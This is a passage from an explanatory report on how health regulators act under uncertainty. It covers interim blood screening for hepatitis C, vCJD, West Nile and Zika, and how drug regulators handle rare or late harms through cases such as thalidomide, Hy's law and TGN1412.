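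All of this suggested the need for a British study. Brian McClelland, who directed the Edinburgh blood service, had proposed one in June 1981 that would follow 600 patients for two years. A working party preferred to use stored samples from a London study of 1969 to 1971. In 1983 it learned that power failures had ruined many of the samples and that the duplicates had been lost when a storage unit closed. By then McClelland had costed a smaller study at £63,000, but no one funded it. The blood services turned their attention to AIDS, and the responsible working party did not meet for three years.

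The working party met again in November 1986 and backed a study of how common the two markers were among donors, without following up the patients who received their blood. Marcela Contreras of the London centre objected that this could not show whether donors with the markers transmitted hepatitis. A Scottish health official, John Forrester, wrote after the meeting that the group had chosen research "of no great significance or scientific interest" because the prospect of it would help to resist pressure for screening. The study's results, reported in April 1990, could not show whether screening would have prevented any hepatitis.

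Forrester had also relied on a count of reported cases in the west of Scotland, which came to 14 in four years. Brian Dow, who had helped make the count, wrote in 1987 that transfusion centres never heard about 99% of cases. The American estimate of one AIDS case per million patients had a similar flaw.

Harold Gunson, who effectively led the English blood service, had made a better estimate in October 1986. He assumed that 3% of 750,000 recipients, or 22,500 people, developed the disease each year. If the two tests prevented 30% to 40% of cases, they would protect 6,750 to 9,000 people a year. The later donor study found high ALT in 3.1% of samples and the core antibody in 1.3% on first testing. With little overlap between the two, screening 2.3 million donations would have meant discarding about 100,000, or 11 to 15 for each case prevented.

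Gunson thought 3% might be too high. If the true rate was a tenth of that, the service would have discarded between 110 and 150 donations for each case prevented. That is a considerable loss, but the Infected Blood Inquiry thought Britain could have replaced about 5% of its donors, since annual donor turnover was already about three times that.

The Infected Blood Inquiry concluded that Britain could and should have introduced the tests in the first half of the 1980s, and had no proper justification for not doing so by January 1987. In 2001, an English court had also found in favour of both tests. The Inquiry called officials' argument circular because they refused to screen without a study but also refused to fund one. It found no clear structure for making the decision, and no sign that anyone had taken the matter to ministers.

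The Inquiry judged people on the facts available at the time but by today's principles, which put patient safety first. Kleinman had earlier complained in *Transfusion Safety Decisions in the 1990s* that official reviews applied later knowledge of how common and severe these infections were, and he called some of the resulting criticism inappropriate. His objection has some force against the Inquiry's earlier date, because American blood banks had better data than Britain and still did not adopt the tests nationally until late 1986. It is much weaker against the finding that Britain spent six years without screening or collecting the evidence it said it needed.

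### A Canadian trial and the arrival of a direct test

Canada did not adopt the substitute tests either, but researchers there ran the missing trial. Between 1988 and 1992 they randomly assigned 4,588 patients to two groups. For 2,311 patients, the researchers withheld any unit of blood that either test flagged. The other 2,277 received blood without regard to the results, as Canadian patients normally did. A non-randomised group of 650 received only their own stored blood. The researchers followed everyone for six months.

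| Cases per 1,000 patients | Flagged units used | Flagged units withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C, before direct screening | 12.6 | 0 |
| All hepatitis after transfusion, before direct screening | 20.2 | 5.0 |
| All hepatitis after transfusion, once direct screening began | 8.6 | 6.8 |

Over the whole trial, withholding flagged units cut hepatitis C by 70%. This evidence is only suggestive, because hepatitis was so rare that a few cases made a large difference. If withholding had no effect, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the first row about 6% of the time. The benefit almost disappeared once laboratories could test for the virus itself (last row).

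The trial reported in 1995, too late to affect the original decision. Canada's delay left more patients exposed but made a randomised comparison possible. The United States no longer had an untested group to compare with, because every accredited blood bank had adopted the tests. In a 1995 statement that appears in CancerNetwork's *Infectious Disease Testing for Blood Transfusions*, an NIH panel could say only that substitute markers "may have contributed" to a 30% to 40% fall in hepatitis after transfusion.

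The United States began screening for hepatitis C antibodies in 1990, according to *Transfusion-transmitted infections*, and Canada began the same year. Britain waited until 1 September 1991, when 23 countries had already started, according to Inquiry chair Brian Langstaff in Pharmaceutical Technology's *Final report says UK infected blood scandal should have been avoided*.

Part of the last delay arose because the British services wanted to evaluate a better version of the test. They had agreed to start screening in July 1991 but postponed the date, although nothing prevented them from screening with one version while they evaluated the next. Huw Lloyd, who ran the Newcastle centre, already had kits and staff, and started in April. The head of the Scottish service called this "disgraceful and mischievous". Gunson then expanded the evaluation, and by early June four more centres were screening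 as part of it. The Inquiry sided with Lloyd and noted that Britain had adopted hepatitis B screening in 1972 with a test expected to catch only about 30% of infected units.

American blood banks, by contrast, had trouble stopping ALT testing. Researchers in 1981 had described it as at best an interim measure. Yet in 1995, five years after direct screening began, blood banks were still losing about 200,000 usable units and 150,000 donors a year because of it, though some of the donors were lost only temporarily. The NIH panel found that ALT testing added little or nothing to the direct test. France ended it only in 2003, according to *Prevalence of hepatitis B and C in blood transfusion center, Oujda Morocco*. *Hepatitis B Virus Blood Screening* reports that several poorer countries still use it because they cannot afford newer methods. American blood banks still test for the core antibody,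 but now to detect hepatitis B itself.

### Variant CJD

In March 1996 Britain reported ten cases of vCJD, a fatal brain disease that people appeared to have caught by eating infected beef. The agent is a prion, an abnormally folded protein. The body does not make useful antibodies against it, and it contains no genetic material for a laboratory to copy, so neither of the usual kinds of blood test could detect it. Nobody knew how many people were carrying it, or whether they could infect others through blood.

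The British government acted on the possibility that variant CJD could spread through blood. From 1998 manufacturers switched to imported plasma for blood products, and by the end of 1999 blood services were filtering the white cells out of every donation, at a cost of tens of millions of pounds a year. White cells were thought to carry much of the infection, but a 2004 experiment with infected hamsters found that filtering removed only 42% of the infectivity in their blood.

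The risk was theoretical until December 2003, when Britain disclosed that a patient had died of vCJD after receiving blood from a donor who later developed the disease. Investigators eventually linked three cases to transfusion. They also found a fourth recipient who carried the infection but had died of something else, and signs of infection in a haemophilia patient treated with British plasma products. All four transfusion recipients had received unfiltered red cells. From April 2004 Britain also turned away donors who had received a transfusion since 1980, in case they had been infected that way and could pass the infection on.

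No one has linked a vCJD case to blood that Britain filtered. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the filter works, because controls on beef had already reduced new infections and vCJD can take many years to appear. A blood service that filters all its blood also has no unfiltered group for comparison. American blood banks created the same problem when they adopted ALT testing everywhere.

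The United States had very little of the disease and screened donors by travel history. In 1999 the FDA recommended turning away anyone who had spent six months or more in Britain between 1980 and 1996. It estimated that this would exclude 2.2% of donors, who accounted for 87% of the time all donors had spent at risk there. In 2002 it shortened the limit to three months and added long stays elsewhere in Europe, bringing the expected loss to about 5% of donors. Such a policy needs no laboratory and starts quickly, but it turns away very large numbers of harmless donors and does not show whether anyone it excluded was infected.

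There is still no validated test for screening donors for vCJD. In 2011 British researchers reported a prototype that detected 15 of 21 blood samples from vCJD patients and raised no false alarms among 169 other samples. However, a test with a false-alarm rate of 1.8% would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 169. A survey of stored appendix tissue, published in 2013, found abnormal prion protein in 16 of 32,441 samples, or about 1 in 2,000. If donors carried the infection at that rate, screening a million of them with the prototype would flag roughly 360 carriers. At a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, it would also flag about 18,000 healthy people, who would have to be told that they might have an incurable disease.

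Testing more healthy people could give a more precise estimate of how often the test gives false positives. It is harder to measure how well the test detects infected donors, because donors have no symptoms and the known positive samples came from patients who were already ill. Researchers would need blood taken before symptoms began from people known to be infected, and almost no such samples exist. Britain has recorded 178 cases in all.

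Regulators still had no test for vCJD, but they relaxed the restrictions as years passed without the epidemic some had feared. In 2019 Britain stopped requiring imported plasma for patients born after 1995, a precaution it had added in the 2000s because those patients had grown up with safer food. In 2021 it allowed manufacturers to use British plasma for antibody treatments again. The FDA dropped its last geographic restrictions for vCJD in 2022, after 23 years. Britain kept filtering blood, which has other medical benefits, and in 2024 it was still turning away donors who had received transfusions.

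### West Nile virus and Zika

In August 2002 doctors in Georgia and Florida found West Nile virus in four people who had received organs from the same donor. Mosquitoes usually spread the virus, but the donor had probably caught it from a blood transfusion. Most infected people feel well, so asking blood donors about symptoms would miss many infections. Investigators traced 23 infections that year to blood from 16 donors.

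Scientists already knew the genetic sequence of West Nile virus, and American laboratories had been screening blood for the genetic material of HIV and hepatitis C since 1999. Manufacturers adapted those methods, and by mid-July 2003, less than eleven months after the alarm, blood centres were screening nearly all American donations for West Nile.

The FDA allowed the tests to be used before they were licensed, under an investigational new drug application, the permission normally used for trials of experimental medicines. Blood centres discarded every unit that tested positive, as they would with a licensed test. They also ran further tests on the sample and asked the donor to come back. A donor who then developed antibodies had probably been infected, while one who never did might have had a false positive. This follow-up gave the manufacturers evidence on the tests' specificity while the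 tests were already protecting patients.

To save money, laboratories tested for West Nile virus in mixtures of 6 or 16 donations, which diluted any virus present. To find infections these tests missed, researchers tested the donations from some mixtures one at a time, and public health officials investigated patients who developed West Nile after a transfusion. In 2003 screening removed more than 800 infected donations from about six million, but at least six patients still caught the virus from blood that contained too little of it for the mixed tests to detect. Blood centres responded by testing donations individually wherever local infections passed a set level. The FDA licensed the first West Nile test in December 2005, and American blood centres still screen for the virus.

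The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over Zika in February 2016, mainly because of birth defects linked to infection in pregnancy. Later that month the FDA told blood centres in places where the virus was spreading to bring in blood from elsewhere until they could test or treat their own. Puerto Rico imported blood from the mainland for about a month, then resumed collecting in April with an investigational test. By 11 June it had screened 12,777 donations and found signs of the virus in 68, about 1 in 190.

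In August the FDA extended testing to every state, giving the places at greatest risk four weeks to comply and the others twelve. Between June 2016 and September 2017 the American Red Cross screened about 4.3 million donations on the mainland and confirmed infection in nine. Its first tests had been positive for 160 donations, so more than nine in ten positives were false, even though the test's specificity was 99.997%.

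The FDA licensed a Zika test in October 2017. In July 2018 it allowed blood centres to test mixed samples instead of individual donations unless local risk rose, and in May 2021 it ended the testing requirement. FDA rules require donor screening for this kind of infection only if it is common enough to affect potential donors, and by 2021 Zika was no longer that common.

### Cost, evidence and an end date

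| Infection and country | Interim measure | Loss of blood or donors | Evidence on whether it worked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C, United States | ALT and core-antibody tests | Predicted: 1.6% to 3% of units for ALT, 4% of donors for the antibody | Predictions, with no comparison group after adoption | ALT testing continued for years after the direct test |
| Variant CJD, Britain | Filtering, imported plasma, exclusion of transfused donors | All British plasma for products; some donors | Almost none from the measures themselves | Piecemeal, from 2019 |
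| Variant CJD, United States | Exclusion by travel history | Predicted: 2.2% of donors, later about 5% | None | In 2022 |
| West Nile, United States | Unlicensed direct test | Few harmless units | Confirmed infections, false alarms and misses | Licensed test replaced it in 2005 |
| Zika, United States | Import of blood, then unlicensed direct test | About 1 in 27,000 mainland units flagged | Confirmed infections and false alarms | Requirement ended in 2021 |

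The West Nile and Zika programmes discarded so little harmless blood that nobody could plausibly argue they would cause a shortage. Opponents of the hepatitis C tests could make that argument, and in Britain it helped keep officials debating for years. But discarding little blood did not automatically make screening worthwhile. Zika screening required testing several million mainland donations to find nine infected ones, and only the testing could have shown how few there were.

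The investigational rules mattered because they tied use of the test to follow-up. A regulator can do the same with a substitute test. In 1986 the FDA could have asked some centres to adopt ALT and core-antibody testing first and compared their patients with those elsewhere, a less rigorous version of what Canada did two years later. Such a comparison would have been harder with vCJD, since any difference might have taken decades to appear.

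The direct tests were also easier to develop because scientists had identified both mosquito-borne viruses before the alarm and could confirm a donor's infection within weeks. No regulatory arrangement could have produced a test for AIDS in January 1983 or a validated one for vCJD in 1998.

For years, American blood centres turned away donors who had recently had malaria or travelled to places where it spreads, because there was no licensed screening test. The FDA licensed one in March 2024, and in January 2025 it proposed that centres test these donors instead of automatically excluding them.

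### How blood services now weigh such decisions

According to Kleinman, criticism of the response to AIDS and hepatitis C strongly influenced later decisions. Blood services became more willing to add precautions, including expensive ones that prevented very few infections. In 2010, specialists met in Toronto to look for a more consistent approach, and the Alliance of Blood Operators, an international association of blood services, then developed a risk-based decision-making framework.

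A blood service using the framework first defines the problem and decides whom to consult. It then estimates the risk to patients, the costs and health effects of each option, and the consequences for the blood supply. It also considers what patients, donors and the public would accept. Finally, it compares the options, makes a decision and records the reasons. The framework is based on the premise that blood can never be free of risk, and is meant to produce measures in proportion to the danger.

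This would have helped with some of the failures in Britain, where committees discussed hepatitis C for years without it being clear who was responsible for deciding. It is less clear what decision it would have led to for vCJD in 1998, when estimates of the eventual number of deaths ranged from hundreds to well over 100,000. Assessors could have worked through several scenarios but would have had no good grounds for choosing among them.

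The framework also gives cost a larger role than the Infected Blood Inquiry would. The Inquiry holds that patient safety is paramount and that cost is relevant but should not be the starting point. Both approaches would probably have led to the adoption of ALT and core-antibody testing in 1986, because Gunson's figures showed a large benefit for a manageable loss of donated blood. They would be more likely to lead to different decisions about whether to keep screening every mainland donation for Zika after the first year of screening had found so little.

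## How do drug regulators approve medicines whose rare or late harms trials cannot detect?

Blood services in 1983 could not test blood for the hazard. Drug regulators usually know more, because a company must test a new medicine on people before selling it, but trials still miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. Regulators approve medicines knowing this, and much of their approach dates back to the sleeping pill thalidomide.

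### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s, and doctors soon prescribed it for morning sickness too. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, a history of the drug. In September 1960 the American firm Merrell asked the FDA for permission to sell it. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. In an FDA oral history, she recalled that her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be an easy case for a beginner.

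American law then gave the FDA 60 days to object, after which approval was automatic. Kelsey and her colleagues objected, and objected again each time Merrell sent more material. They had about thirty doctors' reports, but Kelsey thought most were closer to testimonials than to studies. Animals had tolerated large doses, but the FDA's pharmacologist questioned how much of the drug they had absorbed. Early in 1961 Kelsey came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for some time.

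Kelsey had no evidence that thalidomide caused birth defects, but she reasoned that a drug able to damage an adult's nerves within a few months might harm a fetus exposed for up to nine. The FDA's doctors already knew of other drugs that had injured newborns. Merrell, which had studied thalidomide only in late pregnancy, offered to state on the label that the drug's safety in pregnancy was unknown. In May 1961 Kelsey wrote to the company that the burden of proof "lies with the applicant", as UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* recounts. That November the German maker withdrew the drug after doctors linked it to babies with missing or shortened limbs. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the worldwide toll at more than 10,000 birth defects.

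About 20,000 Americans took thalidomide even though the FDA refused to approve it. Merrell had supplied it to more than 1,000 doctors for "trials", though the list it first gave the FDA named only thirty or forty. It had told many of the doctors that the drug was about to go on sale and that they need not bother much with records. The FDA found about seventeen affected births and traced at least seven of them to tablets from abroad. The loose distribution may also have delayed the discovery that thalidomide caused birth defects. A German researcher who suspected a drug had written to American hospitals to ask about limb defects, and the only reports came from Cincinnati, Merrell's home city. He wrongly believed that thalidomide was on general sale in America, so the lack of reports from elsewhere seemed to rule it out.

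The U.S. *Drug Amendments of 1962* ended automatic approval and gave the FDA 180 days to approve a drug or offer the company a hearing. Companies now had to use "adequate and well-controlled investigations" to prove that a drug worked. The FDA could require animal tests before any human trial, and doctors had to obtain patients' consent, with some exceptions. After approval, companies had to keep records and report patients' outcomes.

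Congress was less specific about safety. It required "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" but did not name any. Companies therefore did not have to use methods that did not yet exist, but the FDA had to refuse a drug if it had too little information to judge the drug's safety. The government must withdraw approval if tests by new methods, weighed with the older evidence, mean that a drug is no longer shown to be safe. If a drug poses an imminent hazard, the responsible cabinet secretary can suspend approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards.

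The 1962 law did not require the study that thalidomide had lacked. The FDA issued guidelines for testing drugs' effects on reproduction in 1966, according to teaching material from the University of Pittsburgh. Such tests might not have revealed thalidomide's harms. *Are animal models predictive for humans?*, a paper sceptical of animal testing, cites a review of later experiments in rats, mice, dogs, primates and many other animals, in which the drug only occasionally caused birth defects. A more useful explanation, from *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers extrapolate doses from animals to people, is that rodents largely resist the effect while rabbits and primates are sensitive to it. Regulators now usually ask for tests in one rodent and one other species, which would have improved the odds of detecting the harm only if the company had chosen a sensitive second species.

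### The rule of three

When a trial records no cases of some harm, the harm may still be fairly common. Suppose each patient has a chance *p* of suffering it. The chance that all *n* patients escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with an empty record, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. They credited the rule to the statistician James Hanley and advised using it when *n* is above 30.

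The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), a standard that regulators and drug companies agreed for Europe, Japan and the United States, sets out how many people should take a drug before approval. It covers drugs for long-term use against non-life-threatening conditions. Companies should normally give such a drug to about 1,500 people, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. The table applies the rule of three to those numbers and to two larger ones.

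| Patients treated, none harmed | Rates the trial excludes |
|---|---|
| 100 (for a year) | Above 1 in 33 |
| 300 (for six months) | Above 1 in 100 |
| 600 (for six months) | Above 1 in 200 |
| 1,500 (for any period) | Above 1 in 500 |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |

A drug that harms 1 in 500 people will injure 2,000 if a million take it. The guideline states that trials are not expected to characterise harms rarer than about 1 in 1,000. It calls for only 100 patients to be treated for a full year because the available information suggested that most side effects first appear within a few months. It also acknowledges that this information was incomplete and that the figure of 100 was largely a matter of judgement and practicality.

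More patients are studied before approval when there is a specific reason for concern, such as late harm in animals or a known danger in a related drug, or when the benefit is too small or uncertain to justify much unknown risk. Fewer may be studied when the disease is rare. Among 200 new medicines, the median number of patients studied before approval was 1,708 for standard medicines and 438 for those that treat rare diseases. A harm that none of 438 patients experienced could still affect up to about 1 in 146.

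The rule works only if investigators followed every patient for long enough and the trial patients resemble those who will take the drug later. It also works only for harms that almost never happen without the drug. Some patients in any large trial of older people will have heart attacks anyway, so researchers can't rely on seeing no cases and have to compare the treated group with another group.

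Statisticians also object that a cautious upper limit makes a poor estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. If none of 1,500 patients suffers any of ten different harms, adding the ten limits of 1 in 500 gives a total risk of up to 1 in 50, but applying the rule to all ten harms together gives a limit of 1 in 500. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the trial results with whatever else researchers know, such as the record of similar drugs, and using the full range of plausible rates. This makes better use of the evidence, but there may be little previous knowledge about a new kind of drug, and the company and the regulator may disagree about what it implies.

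The same difficulty affects patient leaflets. When a side effect is discovered only after approval, regulators tell companies to estimate its frequency from the rule of three instead of from doctors' reports, because nobody knows what share of cases doctors report. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make a harm look more common than it is. With 1,500 trial patients, a reaction that affects 1 in 100,000 could be listed as affecting up to 1 in 500.

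### Liver tests and Hy's law

No company can put 30,000 people through trials of every new drug, so regulators look for milder, more frequent changes that precede the rare, severe harm. This method has worked best for liver failure. According to the FDA's guidance to companies, *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), most drugs that regulators have withdrawn for harming the liver caused death or a transplant in 1 patient in 10,000 or fewer.

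The first sign that a drug is injuring the liver is usually a rise in liver enzymes such as ALT, but this rise alone is a poor warning of severe injury. Almost all drugs that cause liver failure raise these enzymes, but so do aspirin and statins. Tacrine, which does not cause severe liver injury, raises them in as many as half of patients. In the 1970s the liver specialist Hyman Zimmerman noticed that patients who also became jaundiced were in much greater danger, and that 10% to 50% of them died. Jaundice is caused by a buildup of bilirubin, a waste product that the liver clears. The liver has so much spare capacity to clear it that this buildup happens only when the damage is extensive.

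The FDA turned this observation into a test called Hy's law. A trial patient is a Hy's law case if liver enzymes reach at least three times the upper limit of normal and bilirubin exceeds twice its limit, with no sign of a blocked bile duct and no other explanation such as viral hepatitis. Patients on the drug must also have raised enzymes more often than the comparison group. Roughly one in ten Hy's law patients will die of liver failure or need a transplant.

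Looking for Hy's law cases makes a much smaller trial informative. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000, it should produce a Hy's law case in about 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 patients would then have a 95% chance of including at least one Hy's law case. The same chance of seeing liver failure itself would require 30,000 patients.

The FDA refused to approve dilevalol, a blood pressure drug, after two cases of liver injury among about 1,000 patients, and a study in Portugal later revealed fatal liver injuries from the drug. The painkiller bromfenac also caused two cases among 1,195 patients in longer trials, but the FDA approved it in July 1997 for up to ten days' use. Doctors prescribed it to people with arthritis for much longer. Reports of liver failure arrived within six months and continued after a stronger warning, and the drug left the market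 in June 1998. Based on the trials, the predicted rate of severe injury was 1 in 5,000 to 10,000 long-term users, and the estimated rate after approval was about 1 in 10,000. The close match was partly luck, because a prediction based on only two cases could have fallen anywhere from about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 50,000 by chance alone.

The FDA knows of no drug that produced Hy's law cases and then proved safe for the liver in a larger population. But a false alarm would be hard to discover. When one Hy's law case turned up in trials of another blood pressure drug, tasosartan, the FDA asked for a much larger study and the company abandoned the drug, so nobody will learn whether it would have caused liver failure. The FDA also cautions that it cannot give precise figures for the test's sensitivity or specificity, and that a drug that raises liver enzymes may still harm the liver even if trials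 find no Hy's law cases.

### The QT interval and its false alarms

In the 1980s and 1990s, several drugs for minor complaints turned out to cause torsades de pointes, a rare and sometimes fatal disturbance of the heartbeat. One was terfenadine, a popular hay fever remedy that became dangerous when another medicine stopped the body from breaking it down. Almost all of these drugs lengthened the QT interval, the time on a heart trace from when the main pumping chambers become electrically active to when they finish recovering. They did this by blocking hERG, a channel through which potassium leaves heart cells.

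In 2005 regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States adopted a guideline calling for a "thorough QT study" of most new drugs. Healthy volunteers take the drug, usually at more than the normal dose, and at other times take a placebo and an antibiotic known to lengthen the QT interval slightly, which shows whether the study could have detected a small change. A normal interval is around 400 milliseconds, and the result is negative if the upper confidence limit on the average lengthening stays below 10 milliseconds. A positive result does not bar approval, but it leads to closer monitoring in later trials and often to a warning on the label.

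The test rarely misses a dangerous drug, and even its critics accept that unexpected withdrawals for torsades have largely stopped. But it also flags drugs that pose little danger. Verapamil, an old heart drug, blocks the hERG channel strongly but almost never causes torsades, because it also blocks a calcium current that would otherwise help to set off the abnormal beats. Ranolazine, an angina drug, lengthens the interval by several milliseconds, yet a trial in some 6,500 heart patients found no increase in dangerous rhythms. Both drugs reached the market, but companies now screen compounds for hERG blocking long before testing them in people and drop many that fail, so nobody can count the useful medicines lost this way.

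In 2013 the FDA and researchers in several countries began developing a replacement, the Comprehensive in vitro Proarrhythmia Assay. Laboratories measure a drug's effects on several channels in heart cells, and a computer model of a human heart cell uses the results to estimate the risk of torsades. Experts could sort 28 existing drugs into high, intermediate and low risk because decades of use had shown which were dangerous. The researchers used 12 of these drugs to build the model and the other 16 to test it. Companies still measure the QT interval in early trials, but since 2022 international guidelines have let them combine those measurements with laboratory results, in some cases instead of running a thorough QT study.

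### A limit on heart risk for diabetes drugs

In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, and estimated that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43% (confidence interval 3% to 98%). The FDA had approved the drug because it lowered blood sugar, and the approval trials had been too small and short to show whether it also caused heart attacks. Heart attacks are common in people with diabetes, so the agency could not expect even a safe drug's trials to record none, and there was no early warning sign comparable to Hy's law.

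The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) limited how much uncertainty it would accept about the cardiovascular risk of new drugs for type 2 diabetes. Under its December 2008 guidance, a company had to compare serious cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, in patients taking its new drug and in a control group. A risk ratio of 1.0 means no difference between the groups. Before approval, the upper limit of the ratio's 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.8, which rules out an increase in risk of 80% or more. If the limit was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company could sell the drug but had to run another trial to show that the limit was below 1.3.

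The number of events a company needs depends on the limit *L*. If the two groups are equal in size and the drug in fact makes no difference, then for a 90% chance of success

events needed ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln *L*)².

This comes to about 120 events for a limit of 1.8 and about 610 for 1.3. If 2% of patients have an event each year, the 1.8 limit takes about 6,000 patient-years of observation and the 1.3 limit about 30,000. The FDA split the requirement because the extra observation needed for the stricter limit would have delayed every new diabetes drug by years. Even under the stricter limit, a drug that truly raised the risk by 20% would have about a one-in-six chance of passing a trial with 610 events.

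None of the large trials that followed found that a new drug increased heart attacks and strokes. The saxagliptin trial, in 16,492 patients, gave a ratio of 1.00 with an upper limit of 1.12. But 3.5% of patients on the drug were hospitalized with heart failure, compared with 2.8% on placebo, a harm the rule had not been designed to detect. In another trial, empagliflozin cut cardiovascular deaths by 38% in patients who already had heart disease, and doctors now prescribe it partly for that reason. A second review of rosiglitazone's main long-term trial found no clear increase in heart attacks, and in 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug.

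So the alarm that led to the rule may have been false, though the trials it required were useful for other reasons. In 2018 the FDA's advisers voted 10 to 9 to keep the requirement. In March 2020 the agency proposed dropping the two limits, citing trials that had found no added risk. In draft guidance, it asked for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure before approval, with set numbers of patients who were older or had heart or kidney disease. The trial results support the change, but they can't show whether the rule had led companies to abandon riskier compounds before applying for approval.

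### TGN1412 and the first human dose

Regulators face the same problem before a trial starts, when the only evidence comes from animals and laboratory cells. On 13 March 2006, a company running a trial at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave TGN1412 to people for the first time. The drug was an antibody designed to stimulate T cells, which direct much of the immune system. Its German developer, TeGenero, hoped it would treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo.

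The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that had caused no apparent harm in monkeys. Staff gave the infusions about ten minutes apart. Within about 90 minutes, all six men had headaches, fever and falling blood pressure as their immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory chemicals. Their organs then began to fail. All survived after intensive care, but one lost toes and parts of his fingers.

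TGN1412 acts on a protein called CD28. Researchers at a British government laboratory later found that the T cells responsible for the reaction carry CD28 in humans but have lost it in the monkey species the company used, so a larger or longer monkey study would have missed the danger too. An expert group appointed by the British government also calculated that the "low" dose would have occupied about 90% of the men's CD28 receptors.

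In 2007 the European Medicines Agency issued new guidance on first trials in humans. For high-risk drugs, investigators should start near the lowest dose expected to have any effect in people, estimated partly from tests on human cells, rather than at a fraction of the highest dose that did not harm animals. They should also treat one volunteer and wait before treating the next. Neither step requires a test that predicts the reaction. The low dose makes an unforeseen reaction milder, and the wait reduces the number of people who suffer it. A Russian company later restarted trials of the same antibody at about a thousandth of the London dose, and the disaster did not recur.

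Waiting helps only if the harm appears during the wait. In January 2016 a volunteer in Rennes, France, fell ill on his fifth day of taking BIA 10-2474, an experimental drug for pain and other conditions. Investigators had already given single doses and smaller repeated doses to dozens of people without serious problems. The next morning, before they knew how ill he was, they gave another dose to the other five men in his group. The first man died, and the other five were also hospitalized. In 2017 the European Medicines Agency revised its guidance to add detail on repeated dosing and on when investigators must stop.

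### Restrictions and monitoring after approval

When a drug goes on sale, far more people take it than any company could enrol in a trial, which provides some of the evidence about rare or late harms that trials could not. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA general powers to order safety studies after approval, to require label changes and to restrict how a company distributes a dangerous drug.

The FDA had already restricted access to thalidomide, which it approved in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy. Only registered doctors and pharmacies could supply it, and women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. Here regulators knew exactly what the harm was and who was at risk, so these restrictions could prevent most of it.

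Regulators began with much less information about natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug. The FDA approved it in November 2004, and three months later the makers suspended sales because patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. Investigators eventually confirmed three cases among about 3,100 people who had taken the drug in trials. Because natalizumab worked well and some patients had few alternatives, the FDA allowed it back on the market in 2006 under a programme that enrolled every American patient and checked on them regularly. The infection is caused by the JC virus, which many people carry harmlessly. Researchers compared patients who fell ill with others and found that nearly all the risk was among those with antibodies to the virus. In 2012 the FDA cleared a blood test for the antibodies, which supervised use of the drug had made possible. By then more than 200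 of some 100,000 patients had developed the infection.

Harms that take years to appear require longer follow-up. Around 2000, doctors in Paris and London treated 20 boys with a fatal immune deficiency by inserting a working gene into their blood-forming cells. Most recovered their immunity, but five developed leukaemia, generally two to six years later, because the inserted gene had landed beside genes that control cell growth. The FDA now advises up to 15 years of follow-up for treatments that insert genes into a patient's chromosomes or edit them. These include CAR-T therapies, which alter a patient's T cells to attack cancer. By the end of 2023 the agency knew of 22 new T-cell cancers after more than 27,000 CAR-T treatments in the United States, and it required a prominent warning. At that reported rate, about 1 in 1,200, a trial would need about 3,700 patients to have a 95% chance of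 including at least one case. The main trial of the first approved CAR-T therapy had fewer than 100 patients.

Regulators often learn of serious risks only after they approve a drug. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues followed 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third (71) later had a withdrawal, a new warning of the most serious kind or a safety announcement from the agency, typically about four years after approval. Only three drugs were withdrawn. Such events were more common for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant based on a measure not yet shown to predict benefit. The total overstates how often the FDA misjudged a drug, since a new warning may concern a risk that most patients would still accept. It also excludes harms that nobody had noticed when the study ended.

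Much of this depends on companies doing the studies they have promised, and the usual objection is that they do them late. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 600 studies that the FDA had requested for drugs approved in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had completed just over half and had not started about a fifth. Some of the delay comes from difficulty recruiting patients rather than evasion. Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, and some harms are so rare that recruiting enough people takes years. Even a finished study may be too small to rule out a rare harm. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a required study of an inhaled painkiller, whose planners chose 1,250 patients because that was how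 many they could recruit in two years. Finding no cases of liver injury in that many patients would have ruled out only rates above 1 in 417.

A regulator also has less leverage after approval. The 2007 law lets the FDA fine a company that misses its deadlines, but withdrawing the drug would hurt patients who depend on it, and the company knows this. In 1961, Kelsey wanted Merrell to resolve every doubt about thalidomide before approval because, she recalled, withdrawing an approval was "quite a tedious procedure".

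## When may a medicine be sold on a measure not yet shown to predict benefit?

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer or feel better. Both the drug's benefit and its harms are uncertain at approval.

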